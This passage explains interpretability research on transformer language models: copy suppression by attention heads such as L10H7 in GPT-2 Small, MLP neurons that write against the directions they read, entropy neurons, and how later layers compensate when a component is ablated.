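Copy suppression is output suppression because it lowers the logit of a particular token at a particular position. It also comes close to internal erasure, because the head reads a prediction that earlier components wrote and writes a vector that opposes it. But it does this indirectly, since the prediction of "love" at "and" determines where the head attends, while the vector it writes comes from the earlier occurrence of "love". The two cancel because both lie largely along the same unembedding row. The researchers measured changes in logits and attention, so their results do not show what proportion of the original vector remains in the stream, which Janiak and colleagues measured for L0H2 with their projection ratio.

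Suppressing "love" does not change the weights that let the model use the word or explain what it means. L10H7 writes at the position of "and", so later heads can still read the information stored at the position of "love". In a new prompt where "love" has not yet appeared, the head has no earlier copy to attend to. Even within a single prompt, the suppression is usually partial, as in IOI, where "Mary" remains the top prediction after two heads have lowered its score.

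### Why training produces such heads

L10H7 makes GPT-2 Small's predictions less certain. The researchers calculated the entropy of the model's predictions with and without each head's direct contribution. Entropy measures how evenly the model spreads probability over the vocabulary. Most heads lower it, but L10H7 raises it more than any other head. The negative heads L11H10 and L8H10 also raise it noticeably.

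They found a similar pattern for calibration. A model is well calibrated if the words it gives a 70% chance turn out to be right about 70% of the time. On a scale where 0 means perfect calibration and 1 means complete overconfidence, most heads push GPT-2 Small's score up, and L10H7 pushes it down. (*Copy Suppression* also states that removing L10H7's direct effect would make the model underconfident. Removing a head that reduces overconfidence should do the opposite, so this is probably a slip.)

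One theory is that negative heads form because they improve calibration. When the model is already nearly certain, extra confidence can lower the loss only slightly. Raising the probability of a correct word from 98% to 99% lowers the loss by about 0.01, but if that word is wrong, the same change halves the probability left for all the others and raises the loss by about 0.69. A head that holds back confident predictions could therefore reduce the loss overall. The calibration results fit this theory, but they would look the same if better calibration were only a side effect.

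Another possibility is that early layers learn to copy words because words tend to recur, and later heads then learn to correct them when they copy too readily. This would fix mistakes such as "All's fair in love and love". A third theory is that negative heads counteract a side effect of using one matrix for both the starting vectors and the unembedding, which makes the current word's starting vector push towards predicting that word again. But Pythia models, which use two separate matrices, also have copy suppression heads, though weaker ones.

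The function words that L10H7 fails to suppress do not help decide between these theories. Their unembedding vectors are smaller than average, so the model may be less likely to predict them overconfidently or repeat them by accident. Seeing "the" once also gives little information about whether it will appear again, so copying it in early layers would do little to improve predictions.

The researchers proposed checking partway through training whether negative heads appear together with copying. *Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026) provides evidence of this kind from Pythia models, whose developers released 154 checkpoints of each training run. Early in training, the models do worse than chance on IOI. After 2,000 steps, the 160-million-parameter model prefers "Mary" to "John" only 31.7% of the time, although its predictions of ordinary text keep improving during this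 period.

Dahiya and Blondin found that, at that stage, a group of attention heads was copying the repeated name. Replacing these heads' prompt-specific output with an average raised the logit difference by 0.80. When the researchers swapped the name that the heads read at its first mention, the heads' contribution shifted to the new name, which is good evidence of copying.

At this point, L8H9, the head that later does most to suppress "John", gave less than 1% of its attention to the second "John" and barely changed that name's logit. A thousand steps later it gave that position 85% of its attention. By the end of training it gave 93% and strongly lowered the logit for "John". Dahiya and Blondin then transplanted the head's final weights into the early model without changing anything else. The average logit difference rose from −0.75 to 0.85, about 35% of the way to its final value. In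 larger Pythia models with 410 million and 1 billion parameters, similar transplants moved it 68% and 41% of the way.

Copying therefore developed before suppression in these models, as the theory about excessive copying predicts. The idea that training corrects overconfidence fits less well, at least on these prompts, because the early model gave "John" an average probability of only 2.4%. A shared embedding and unembedding matrix can't explain a head in Pythia, which uses separate matrices. But the order alone does not show that copying caused suppression to develop. Dahiya and Blondin point out that the training data might have produced the same order for other reasons, and that testing this would require intervening during training.

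Unlike L10H7, which lowers "Mary", L8H9 lowers "John", the wrong answer, and so improves the model's performance on IOI. Both heads reduce a name that earlier heads copied, but L8H9 may work by a different mechanism.

### Evidence from other models

The evidence that other models contain heads like L10H7 comes mostly from how those heads behave. *Copy Suppression* measures how much many heads in GPT-2, Pythia and other small models suppress the correct name in IOI, and how much they suppress the correct token in repeated random sequences. Among heads that do both, the two scores correlate strongly, and L10H7 has the highest of each. This supports the idea that negative name movers and anti-induction heads are the same kind of head observed on different tasks. The largest model tested was a Pythia model with about 6 billion parameters.

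*Copy Suppression* also repeats the attention-circuit analysis on GPT-2 Medium. The two heads that stood out most were among the three that most lowered the right answer's score in IOI. Because the analysis examines the heads' weights, it is stronger evidence than similar behaviour alone, but it covers only where the heads attend.

In the 7 and 13 billion parameter versions of Llama 2, some heads suppress copied words in ordinary text, but each has far less influence on the logits than L10H7 has in GPT-2 Small. The researchers suggest that larger models spread copy suppression over more heads. Some of these heads suppress copying in ordinary text but not in repeated random sequences, so they may also be more specialised. On IOI, the Llama models showed no clear division between heads that raise the right name and heads that lower it, and they may solve the task in a different way. A full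 account of copy suppression therefore exists only for one head in GPT-2 Small, a model from 2019.

### Negative heads and backup heads

When Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers in GPT-2 Small, the logit difference on IOI fell by only 5%, although they had expected the model to fail at the task. Other heads had begun to copy "Mary" to the output, an early example of self-repair. The researchers selected eight of these heads as backup name movers.

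The negative heads also contributed to the recovery. With fewer components predicting "Mary", they had less to suppress, so removing the name movers also removed some of the opposition to "Mary". Self-repair of this kind, where an erasing component falls quiet because its target has gone, is called anti-erasure. A backup head reaches the same result by different means:

| Type of head | When name movers copy a name | When the head attends to a name |
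|---|---|---|
| Negative | It attends to that name more | It lowers that name's logit |
| Backup | It attends to that name less | It raises that name's logit |

Ablating the name movers makes the negative heads attend less to "Mary" and suppress it less, while the backup heads attend more to it and copy it more.

The heads' weights show the same contrast. For each of 141 names, the researchers calculated how a later head's attention would rank all the names after a name mover from layer 9 had copied that name. For both negative heads, the copied name typically ranked first. For three of the backup heads (L10H2, L10H10 and L11H2), it ranked at or near the bottom, with a median rank between 136 and 141.

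To divide the credit for self-repair, the researchers measured each later component's direct effect on the logit difference before the ablation, $x_c$, and after it, $y_c$. A component's share is

$$\frac{y_c - x_c}{\sum_i (y_i - x_i)}$$

where the sum runs over all the components after the name movers. Suppose their contributions rise by 2.0 in total, and the negative heads' contribution goes from −1.50 to −0.72. The negative heads have added 0.78 by opposing "Mary" less, which is 39% of the total. That is the share the researchers found for L10H7 and L11H10 together, although the other numbers here are invented. It applies to one task in one model.

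A further experiment linked the negative heads' behaviour to the name movers. The researchers changed only what the negative heads received from the name movers, substituting the name movers' output on a sentence with unrelated names. The negative heads then attended almost equally to "Mary" and the first "John", with a difference of 0.08 for L10H7 and 0.0006 for L11H10.

This may also explain an odd result from Wang and colleagues. After they ablated the name movers, L10H7's effect on the logit difference changed from negative to positive. If the head had only stopped suppressing "Mary", its effect would have been near zero. But "John" appears twice in the sentence, so a head that attends about equally to each occurrence of a name could suppress "John" more than "Mary", which would raise the difference.

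Erramilli (2026), in *Mechanistic Tomography*, measured these groups of heads again by intervening on several at once. The interaction between two groups is the difference between their joint effect and the sum of their separate effects. Erramilli tested three pairs of groups, and the interaction between the name movers and the negative name movers improved predictions of new interventions the most. We would expect a large interaction here if the negative heads perform copy suppression, since their effect would depend on whether there is a copied prediction to suppress.

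The two negative heads also compensate for each other. L11H10 has less left to suppress when L10H7 has already lowered "Mary", so it does more when L10H7 is missing. This compensation accounts for up to half of L10H7's indirect effect on the loss. Ablating either head alone therefore understates how much the two suppress together.

The amount of the "Mary" unembedding vector in the residual stream affects the negative heads' attention. When the researchers added more of this vector to the heads' queries, the heads attended more to "Mary". In the simplest version of the theory, all these heads would respond to this signal alone. But when the researchers broke down the difference between L10H7's attention to "Mary" and to "John", the part of the name movers' output at right angles to the unembedding vector contributed slightly more than the part along it. They do not know what this other part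 represents.

The unembedding vector seems to matter even less for backup heads. Removing it from the name movers' output that backup heads receive left most of these heads' contributions nearly unchanged. An edit that removed only the "Mary" direction from the stream would therefore probably weaken the negative heads' response without stopping it, and barely affect most backup heads.

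## Neurons that write against what they read

An attention head such as L10H7 can draw on any earlier word, so researchers had to run experiments to learn which predictions it opposes. An MLP neuron is easier to inspect because its input and output weights are fixed vectors in the residual stream's space, and comparing them shows whether the neuron writes against the direction it reads. Elhage and colleagues suggested in 2021 that opposed weights might be a sign of memory management. Researchers have since counted such neurons in more than a dozen models but have much less evidence about what the neurons do when the models run.

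### How one neuron removes a direction

Suppose a neuron's input weights are a vector $u$ of length one and its output weights are $-0.8u$. Its activation function is ReLU, the simplest kind, which turns negative values into zero. If we ignore normalisation, and the stream contains an amount $x$ along $u$, the amount afterwards is

$$x' = x - 0.8\max(0, x)$$

If $x$ is 5, the neuron writes $-4u$ and leaves 1. If $x$ is −3, the neuron stays silent and the −3 remains.

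The linear projection used for concept erasure would turn both amounts into zero. The neuron removes much less information because it only shrinks positive amounts to a fifth of their size, so a later component with large enough input weights could still distinguish a 5 from a 2. With output weights of exactly $-u$, the 5 and the 2 would both become zero, but a later component could still distinguish either of them from −3. Shrinking negative amounts to a fifth as well takes a second neuron that reads $-u$ and writes $0.8u$.

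Most neurons in GPT-2 also add a constant, called a bias, before the activation function. A bias of −2 would make the example neuron ignore amounts below 2. A bias of +10 would keep it active on almost every input, and it would then turn 5 into −7 and −3 into −8.6. The gap between the two inputs shrinks from 8 to 1.6, so a neuron that is almost always on can shrink differences between positive and negative amounts, but it also adds a large constant. Such neurons may be common. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024), Wes Gurnee and colleagues compared neurons' input and output weights in GPT-2 and Pythia. They found that the two were nearly opposite in most of the neurons that fired very often, but did not explain why.

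The usual measure of opposition is the cosine similarity between a neuron's input and output weights, or input-output cosine, which is −1 in the example. It depends on the direction of the output weights but not their size, so it would still be −1 if they were $-0.01u$, which removes 1% of a positive amount, or $-2u$, which turns 5 into −5.

Normalisation also affects how much the neuron removes. If it divides the stream by 10 before the neuron reads it, the neuron's input is 0.5 instead of 5, and it writes $-0.4u$, leaving 4.6 of the original 5. The same weights therefore remove a smaller share of the component along $u$ when the stream has a larger norm.

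GPT-2's smooth activation function, GELU, gives small negative outputs for some negative inputs. This hardly matters in the example, where the neuron would change −3 by only about 0.003. But treating GELU as a ReLU is not always safe. *Negative pre-activations differentiate syntax* (2025) identifies a group of neurons that use the negative range to separate words such as determiners and prepositions, and disabling that range in these neurons damages the model.

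### Neurons that remove the current word

In 2023, Kearney at MIT distinguished "erasure" neurons from "preserve" neurons in GPT-2 and the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J. Elena Voita and colleagues then found a more specific case in OPT, a family of ReLU models. Some neurons in the early layers fire only on particular tokens or short phrases. The researchers projected these neurons' output weights onto the vocabulary and found that they promote likely next tokens and also suppress the token that triggered them.

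OPT, like GPT-2, uses the same matrix for its token embeddings and its unembedding, so leftover traces of the current word make the model more likely to repeat it. A neuron that detects the word and writes against it would reduce this effect, which may help the model predict the next word. It would also free a direction for other uses. The projection onto the vocabulary cannot show which benefit led training to produce the neuron.

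In 2024, Sheridan Feucht and colleagues reported a related effect, which they called token erasure, in Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. Llama 2 splits "northeastern" into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern", none of which means "north" or "east". They trained linear probes to identify the current and preceding tokens from the stream at one position. At the last token of a multi-token word or name, the probes' accuracy dropped sharply in the early layers. They think the model replaces the pieces with a representation of the whole word. They also used the drop to find groups of tokens that the model seems to treat as units.

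The drop is weaker evidence of internal erasure than the cancellation of L0H2's output in GELU-4L. The information may only have moved into a form that the probe cannot read, or new content may have obscured it, as with a token that fades from the logit lens. Feucht and colleagues showed that token identity becomes harder for the probe to read at these positions, but did not trace this to neurons that read the token and write its negative.

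### Gated neurons

Most recent language models use gated neurons, which have two sets of input weights. In the common version, SwiGLU, a neuron adds

$$\text{Swish}(w_{gate} \cdot h)\,(w_{in} \cdot h)\,w_{out}$$

to the stream, where $h$ is the normalised stream. Swish resembles ReLU but dips slightly below zero for negative inputs, to about −0.28 at its lowest. The first factor, the gate, controls how strongly the neuron responds. The second can be positive or negative, so the neuron can either add its output weights or subtract them.

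Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, sorted gated neurons by comparing their gate weights, linear input weights $w_{in}$ and output weights. They counted two of these vectors as related if their cosine was above 0.5 or below −0.5. A neuron whose output weights oppose $w_{in}$ is a depletion neuron if its gate weights are also related to its output weights, with either sign, and a conditional depletion neuron if they are not. Neurons whose output weights agree with $w_{in}$ are enrichment neurons, which can also be conditional.

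Unlike the ReLU example, a conditional depletion neuron can shrink both positive and negative amounts along the direction it reads. Let $w_{in} = u$ and $w_{out} = -u$, and suppose other content in the stream sets the gate's output to $g$. The neuron then changes an amount $x$ along $u$ to $(1-g)x$. With $g = 0.8$, it turns 5 into 1 and −3 into −0.6, as a partial linear projection would. With $g = 0$, it does nothing. With $g = -0.2$, which Swish allows, it turns 5 into 6, strengthening the direction it usually weakens.

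A plain depletion neuron reads the same direction through both its gate and its input weights. Suppose $w_{gate}$ and $w_{in}$ are both $u$, $w_{out}$ is $-0.16u$, and $x$ is the amount of $u$ in the input. The neuron multiplies the two readings, so the amount it removes grows roughly with the square of $x$. It removes about 80% of $x$ when $x$ is 5, but only about 12% when $x$ is 1. When $x$ is −3, it pushes $x$ very slightly further from zero.

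Gerstner and Schütze found that the gate of a "conditional" neuron often detects the same concept as the linear input but reads it from a different direction, although the name suggests that the gate checks for something unrelated, such as whether the next word should be a verb. For example, the vectors $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ are at right angles, yet each has a cosine of 0.71 with $(1,1)$. A neuron that uses the first for its gate and the second for its linear input responds strongly only when both indicate the concept, so it detects the concept more precisely than a neuron that reads one direction twice.

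### How many neurons oppose their inputs

Gerstner and Schütze applied this classification to 12 models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral, OLMo, Qwen and Yi families, with up to 9 billion parameters. In all 12, the median cosine between $w_{in}$ and $w_{out}$ is positive in the early layers and negative in the last ones. They suggest that early layers add related information to a concept, such as facts about a country when its name appears, and that late layers remove attributes that aren't needed for the next prediction.

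A negative median makes it tempting to conclude that most neurons in the late layers are erasers. It means only that more than half of them have a cosine below zero, and −0.05 counts as much as −0.9. The class sizes for OLMo-7B, one of the 12 models, are very different from what the median suggests:

| Class | Output weights and $w_{in}$ | Output weights and gate | Neurons | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
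| Depletion | Opposed | Related | 847 | 0.2% |
| Conditional depletion | Opposed | Unrelated | 12,483 | 3.5% |
| Proportional change | Unrelated | Related | 23,942 | 6.8% |
| Orthogonal output | Unrelated | Unrelated | 192,377 | 54.6% |
| Conditional enrichment | Agree | Unrelated | 122,347 | 34.7% |
| Enrichment | Agree | Related | 260 | 0.1% |

The two depletion classes together make up 3.8% of the model's 352,256 neurons, and there are about nine enrichment neurons for every depletion neuron. The share varies between models and layers. Conditional depletion neurons are most common in the OLMo family, and in OLMo-1B they reach 17% of the neurons in the tenth of 16 layers.

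The cutoff of 0.5 is far beyond chance, since two random vectors in OLMo-7B's 4,096-dimensional stream typically have a cosine within about 0.016 of zero. But a neuron with a cosine of −0.5 still writes more new content than it cancels. For every unit of output, 0.5 goes against the input direction and 0.87 goes at right angles to it. Gerstner and Schütze found very few neurons with a cosine close to −1, so a typical depletion neuron deletes what it reads and also writes something else.

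A looser criterion counts many more neurons. Oh, Ahn and Yu (2026), in *Reader-Writer Coupling in Transformer MLPs*, trained GELU models with 29, 124 and 405 million parameters. For each neuron, they multiplied the lengths of the input and output vectors by the cosine between them, after adjusting the input vector for normalisation and for how strongly the neuron responds on real text. In the simple ReLU example, this product would be −0.8 whenever the neuron is active, so unlike the cosine, it reflects how much the neuron removes. The product was negative for 83.2% of neurons in the largest models, compared with half before training. Among the 16 neurons in each layer with the largest absolute values, 98.5% were negative.

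The figures of 83.2% and 3.8% are compatible, since the first counts any negative value and the second only cosines below −0.5. The models also differ in size, training and type of neuron. Even so, Oh and colleagues show that opposition is systematic. The negative sign appears within the first few percent of training, before the coupling has grown strong, and opposition does not develop when the training text has no word order. When the researchers reassigned output vectors to different neurons partway through training, the output vectors changed to fit their new input vectors, while the input vectors stayed the same.

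Such widespread opposition may be a kind of damping. In most of the middle layers of the 405-million-parameter models, the MLP as a whole writes against most of the directions it reads. This would limit growth along any one direction, whether or not that direction held a message the model had finished using. Memory management, as Elhage and colleagues described it, would have to select the messages that were no longer needed.

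Findings also differ somewhat on where in a network opposition is strongest. Gerstner and Schütze report that the GPT-2 neurons they would class as depletion neurons are mostly in the earlier layers, while those in gated models are mostly in the later ones. The OPT neurons that push against the current word are also in early layers. Networks may remove the current word mainly in early layers and clear unused attributes mainly in late ones, but the type of activation function may also matter, and no study here separates these two explanations.

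### Suppressing a word without reading it

A neuron can suppress a word without reading that word's direction from its input. Gurnee and colleagues looked for such neurons using only the output weights, comparing each neuron's output vector with the unembedding row of every token in the vocabulary. For most neurons, the resulting values form a bell shape. For a few, almost all the values are near zero and a small group of tokens lies far to one side (high kurtosis and strong skew). If that group is on the positive side, the neuron promotes those tokens and is called a prediction neuron; if it is on the negative side, the neuron suppresses them and is called a suppression neuron.

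Gurnee and colleagues observed that suppression neurons tend to fire when a token from their group is plausible but not certain. This resembles copy suppression by L10H7, but a neuron does not have to fire under those conditions to count as a suppression neuron. For example, a neuron that lowered the logits of all four-digit years whenever a sentence mentioned food would also qualify.

Gerstner and Schütze compared the two classifications in OLMo-7B. Of 410 suppression neurons, none was a depletion neuron, one was a conditional depletion neuron, and the rest had output weights unrelated to $w_{in}$. The exact count is unreliable because a gated neuron can either add or subtract its output weights, and the researchers had to guess the typical sign from the weights. Counting prediction and suppression neurons together avoids that guess. Of these 1,729 neurons, 275 (16%) belong to one of the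 depletion classes. That is well above the 3.8% among all neurons, but most neurons with a strong effect on particular words are still outside the depletion classes.

Depletion neurons may also act through later attention heads. Gerstner and Schütze identified 21 neurons in OLMo-7B whose output strongly pushes a later head's attention toward the token that marks the start of the text, effectively switching the head off. Seventeen of these were depletion neurons. One of the 17, in the second-to-last layer, has this effect on 15 heads in the last layer. Its output may weaken the direction it reads, but it also serves as a signal to those heads.

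### Entropy neurons

Entropy neurons lower a model's confidence without suppressing any particular word. Alessandro Stolfo and colleagues described this mechanism in GPT-2, Llama 2 and other models in 2024. These neurons write along directions that the unembedding maps to almost zero, so their output has very little direct effect on any logit. But their output increases the norm of the final residual stream. The last normalisation step then divides the whole stream by a larger number, which brings all the logits closer together.

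As an exaggerated example, suppose the part of the stream that the unembedding reads has length 5, and an entropy neuron adds a vector of length 12 at right angles to it. The total length rises from 5 to 13, so normalisation shrinks the readable part to 5/13 of its former size. If the top word led the runner-up by 2.6 logits, it still leads, but only by 1.0, and its odds against the runner-up fall from about 13:1 to less than 3:1.

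A drop in a model's confidence is poor evidence of erasure. An entropy neuron lowers confidence but keeps every concept in the residual stream in the same proportion to the others, so a probe that could detect a concept before could still detect it afterwards. The attention head L10H7 in GPT-2 Small also lowers confidence, but by reducing the logits of particular words.

The categories can still overlap. Gerstner and Schütze found two entropy neurons in OLMo-7B, both in the last layer, and both were conditional depletion neurons. With its gate open, such a neuron would reduce content along a direction that the unembedding ignores, which would reduce the norm of the residual stream and make the model more confident. This would be erasure in the geometric sense, but the erased content would affect the model's confidence rather than represent a concept.

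### What the weights can prove

If a ReLU neuron has no bias and its input and output weights are fully opposed, it writes against its input direction whenever the stream contains a positive amount along that direction. This follows from the weights alone, because the neuron computes its opposing write from what it reads. For attention heads, Janiak and colleagues needed a patching experiment to rule out a shared cause.

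The weights do not show how often that happens, and for gated neurons they may not even show what the neuron usually does. Neuron 9634 in the last layer of OLMo-7B, whose weights relate to the word "again", has an input-output cosine of −0.85 and is among the clearest cases of depletion that Gerstner and Schütze describe. Its gate opens when the residual stream points away from "again", and the neuron then makes the stream point away less strongly.

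Gerstner and Schütze (2026) used *GLUScope*, a tool for inspecting gated neurons, to look at where this neuron fires in about 20 million tokens of text. Based on the weights, they had expected its gate and linear input to have related signs most of the time, so that its activation would usually have one particular sign, but it often had the other. The strongest activations had no clear connection with "again". The interpretable ones were much weaker and occurred where "again" was a likely next word, for example after "once". Although its weights put it firmly in the depletion class, the neuron strengthened "again" in these cases, where the gate was slightly negative and "again" was already among the model's top predictions.

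The class of a conditional depletion neuron three layers from the end can also be misleading, because the neuron can promote a word. It responds when the residual stream points away from "these" and towards words such as "today" and "nowadays". Writing against that input cancels the negative component along the "these" direction, which raises the logit of "these". This is sensible because the text may continue with "these days".

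The median cosine of a layer's neurons is a poor guide to whether the layer removes more than it adds. The weights of the 12 gated models suggest enrichment in early layers and depletion in late ones, nearly the reverse of the pattern that Csordás and colleagues found in Llama 3.1 70B. The two results are compatible because Csordás and colleagues measured what whole layers, including their attention heads, write on real prompts, while the median cosine gives every neuron equal weight, however rarely it fires.

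Besides analysing the weights, Oh and colleagues reversed the output vectors of the opposed neurons, which shifted the models' predictions towards common tokens. The models therefore depend on the sign of these outputs. However, the result does not show that the neurons' normal function is to erase, because reversing a neuron is harsher than silencing it: the neuron adds what it would have removed. Oh and colleagues found that neurons in later layers read much of what the opposed neurons write, which suggests that their output also carries information forward.

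To establish that a neuron performs erasure, researchers could apply the patching test from GELU-4L to the neuron and an earlier component that writes along its input direction. They would then measure how much of that component's output survives the whole layer, since other neurons might restore what this one removes. Silencing the neuron would show whether later components do worse when the leftover content remains. Ablating the earlier component instead would also quiet the neuron, and this quieting is the source of anti-erasure. Gerstner and Schütze left ablation experiments to future work. Weights can help researchers choose candidates for such a test. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026), the alignment between what one component writes and what later ones read predicts how strongly they respond, though not whether they oppose or reinforce it.

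### Whether a single neuron is the right unit

All these counts assume that neurons can meaningfully be classified one at a time. Many researchers have doubted this, because a network can represent more concepts than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap, and a neuron may then take part in several unrelated computations. Overlap also produces connections that serve no purpose, which *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* calls interference weights. A modest negative cosine might be a side effect of such weights.

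Recent work is more favorable to neurons as units for interpreting a model. The main alternative is the sparse autoencoder, which learns a larger set of directions from a model's activations so that only a few are active at once. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in "Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis", found that MLP neurons describe a model's computations about as sparsely as these learned directions do. In "Neural Networks Are Already Clean" (October 2026), Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire estimated that roughly 90% of the neurons in one open language model have one main function, if positive and negative activations count separately. Anthropic researchers reported in "Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1" (November 2026) that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once. Oskin described the question as unsettled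 in September 2026, before the last two papers appeared.

Cammarata's condition matters for erasure. The "again" neuron behaves differently depending on the signs of its gate and linear input, so one label for the whole neuron is too coarse. Classifying each combination of signs separately and recording how often it occurs would be better, and *GLUScope* makes this possible.

Erasing something may take several neurons, even if each neuron has one clear function. Oh and colleagues measured how symmetric each MLP layer's response is. In a symmetric response, if a push along direction A changes the output along direction B, the same push along B changes the output along A by the same amount. In the middle layers, only about a third of this symmetry came from neurons that write along the direction they read. The rest came from pairs of neurons in which each writes along the direction the other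 reads.

Two ReLU neurons can together erase a concept even if neither would count as a depletion neuron. Suppose one reads $(1,0)$ and writes $(0,-1)$, and the other reads $(0,1)$ and writes $(-1,0)$. Each has an input-output cosine of zero. If the stream contains $(3,3)$, the first adds $(0,-3)$ and the second adds $(-3,0)$, leaving $(0,0)$. A concept that the model stored along $(1,1)$ would be erased whenever it was positive. The 3.8% for OLMo-7B could therefore underestimate erasure as easily as overestimate it.

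## How later layers compensate when a component is removed

When a researcher ablates a component, later neurons that normally counteract its output subtract less, so the prediction worsens less than the component's direct effect would suggest. McGrath and colleagues observed this in 2023, along with another response in which a later layer takes over some of the ablated component's function. Both are called self-repair, and much of the research since then has tried to measure how much each contributes.

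### The Hydra effect

McGrath and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter model with 32 layers and the same design as DeepMind's Chinchilla. They gave it 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", and recorded the logit of the model's top prediction, which is "baseball" in this example. They then ablated the attention and MLP layers one at a time at the last position of the prompt.

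For most layers and prompts, ablating a layer had a smaller effect than the layer's direct effect. The researchers had expected the ablation's effect to be at least as large, because ablation removes the layer's own contribution and also deprives later layers of input.

To find out why, they recalculated the direct effect of every later layer after each ablation. In one example, they ablated the attention heads of layer 18, and those of layer 20 then contributed much more to the top prediction, while other attention layers hardly changed. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster in Greek myth that grew new heads to replace lost ones. Some MLP layers that had been lowering the logit of the top prediction in the intact model also lowered it less after the ablation.

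As in the toy model from the same study, these two responses can look identical from outside, even when the compensation is only partial. Suppose the early component contributes 1.0, and the later one offsets 70% of any loss:

| Later component | Its contribution, intact | Output, intact | Its contribution, after ablation | Output, after ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eraser | −0.7 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
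| Backup | 0 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

The output falls by 0.3 in both rows, so a researcher can only tell them apart by looking at what the later component was doing before the ablation.

McGrath and colleagues measured compensation by summing the changes in direct effect across all later layers, then fitting a line relating this total to the ablated layer's direct effect. The slope is the share of the lost contribution that later layers restore, and the variance explained measures how predictable the restoration is across prompts. For attention layer 23, the line explained 92% of the variance in the downstream changes. The slope was below 1 at every layer after layer 13, and in the middle layers compensation restored about 70% of the lost logit. Removing a middle layer that contributed 2.0 to the "baseball" logit would therefore lower that logit by only about 0.6.

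The relationship was strong only at intermediate depths. Ablating an early layer did a lot of damage, but early layers work mainly by supplying input to other components, so they have almost no direct effect for later layers to restore. The last layers have few components after them to compensate for their removal.

The source of the compensation also shifted with depth. After ablations in early layers, changes in later attention layers contributed considerably more. By layer 22 the MLP response was the better predictor of total compensation, and at layer 23 almost all the compensation came from MLP layers lowering the logit less. Compensation was thus most regular where it was mainly anti-erasure, which is also where the idea that new heads replace old ones fits worst.

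The experiment measured only contributions to the logit. When attention layer 20 compensated, it may have replaced only the missing contribution to the answer's logit, or also intermediate results that other layers would have used. McGrath and colleagues point out that distinguishing these possibilities would require ablating several layers at once.

### Measuring the repair of a single head

Ablating a whole layer is a drastic change, and factual prompts are a narrow kind of text. Rushing and Nanda therefore ablated one attention head at a time on ordinary text, in models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama families. For the smaller models they used a million tokens each. At every token they calculated

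$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}}$$

where $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the logit of the correct next token and $\Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}}$ is the change in the head's own direct effect on it. They used resample ablation, and a head's output on unrelated text usually contributes close to nothing to the correct token. The second term is therefore roughly the head's original direct effect with a minus sign, and self-repair is whatever part of the change in the logit this loss does not account for.

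For many heads in Pythia-1B, ablating the head lowered the correct logit by less than the head's direct effect, averaged over all tokens. Most heads matter on only a few tokens, so Rushing and Nanda also looked at the 2% of tokens where each head's direct effect was largest. Many heads in the later layers showed repair on these tokens too, in every model family they tested, though the amount differed widely even between heads in the same layer.

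The effect varied much more between individual tokens. For some, later components restored almost nothing. For others, they restored more than the head had contributed, so removing a helpful head raised the correct token's logit. In other cases, later components did worse without the head, which Rushing and Nanda call downstream breakage and do not count as repair. Head L20H14 in Pythia-410M had large direct effects on some tokens, but these had no clear relationship with how the logit changed when the researchers removed the head.

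This finding and the orderly line at layer 23 in the DeepMind model can both hold because they concern different quantities. Suppose a head's direct effect varies between tokens with a standard deviation of 0.5, and later components restore 90% of it, with a random error whose standard deviation is 0.15. The direct effect then explains 90% of the variance in the compensation but only 10% of the variance in the logit change, because compensation has removed most of the variation due to the direct effect and left the error. McGrath and colleagues also averaged over several substitutes, which would have removed some of the noise.

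Partial repair is a limited problem for researchers who use ablation to find the important parts of a network, because a few components usually matter far more than the others and still stand out when repair halves their apparent effect. It is a bigger problem for borderline components, where differences in the amount of repair can decide which ones a researcher includes.

### Repair by normalisation

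Rushing and Nanda found that some heads were repaired even though no components came after them. In Pythia models, a layer's attention heads and MLP work in parallel, so only the final normalisation and the unembedding follow the last layer's heads, and the normalisation was responsible for the repair.

It divides the residual stream $r$ by a factor $S$, which is proportional to the stream's length. If $L$ is the direction that the unembedding reads for the correct token, then

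$$\text{logit} = \frac{r \cdot L}{S}$$

Ablating a head in the last layer changes the stream to $r + \Delta H$ and the factor to $S'$. The new logit is

$$\text{logit}' = \frac{(r + \Delta H)\cdot L}{S'} = \frac{S}{S'}\left(\text{logit} + \Delta\text{DE}\right)$$

where $\Delta\text{DE} = \Delta H \cdot L / S$ is the change in the head's direct effect at the original scale. Subtracting the old logit gives

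$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

Suppose the correct token has a logit of 15, the head contributed 0.5 of that, and the ablation shortens the stream enough to make $S/S'$ equal to 1.02. The first term is $0.02 \times 15 = 0.30$ and the second is $1.02 \times (-0.5) = -0.51$, so the logit falls by 0.21. The 2% change in scale offsets more than half of the loss because it applies to the whole logit, not just the head's share. If $S/S'$ were above about 1.035, the logit would rise.

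When a head strongly supports the correct token, other components usually support it too, so the head's output points partly in the same direction as the rest of the stream. Removing that output therefore tends to shorten the stream, and replacing it with the head's output on an unrelated text is unlikely to restore the length. Rushing and Nanda checked this on a last-layer head in Pythia-160M, using the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest. The ratio $S/S'$ was above 1 for 91% of those tokens with resample ablation, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. For another head in that layer, zero ablation sometimes raised the correct token's logit even though the head had been supporting it.

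But normalisation multiplies every token's logit by the same ratio, so it protects the model's answer less than these figures suggest. Suppose the runner-up in the example has a logit of 13 and the head did not affect it. The correct token's lead was 2.0 before the ablation. Afterwards it would be 1.5 without the change in scale and 1.53 with it. Normalisation therefore restores 58% of the lost logit but only 6% of the lost lead. It restores more of the lead over unlikely tokens, about 0.2 for a token that started 10 logits below the correct one.

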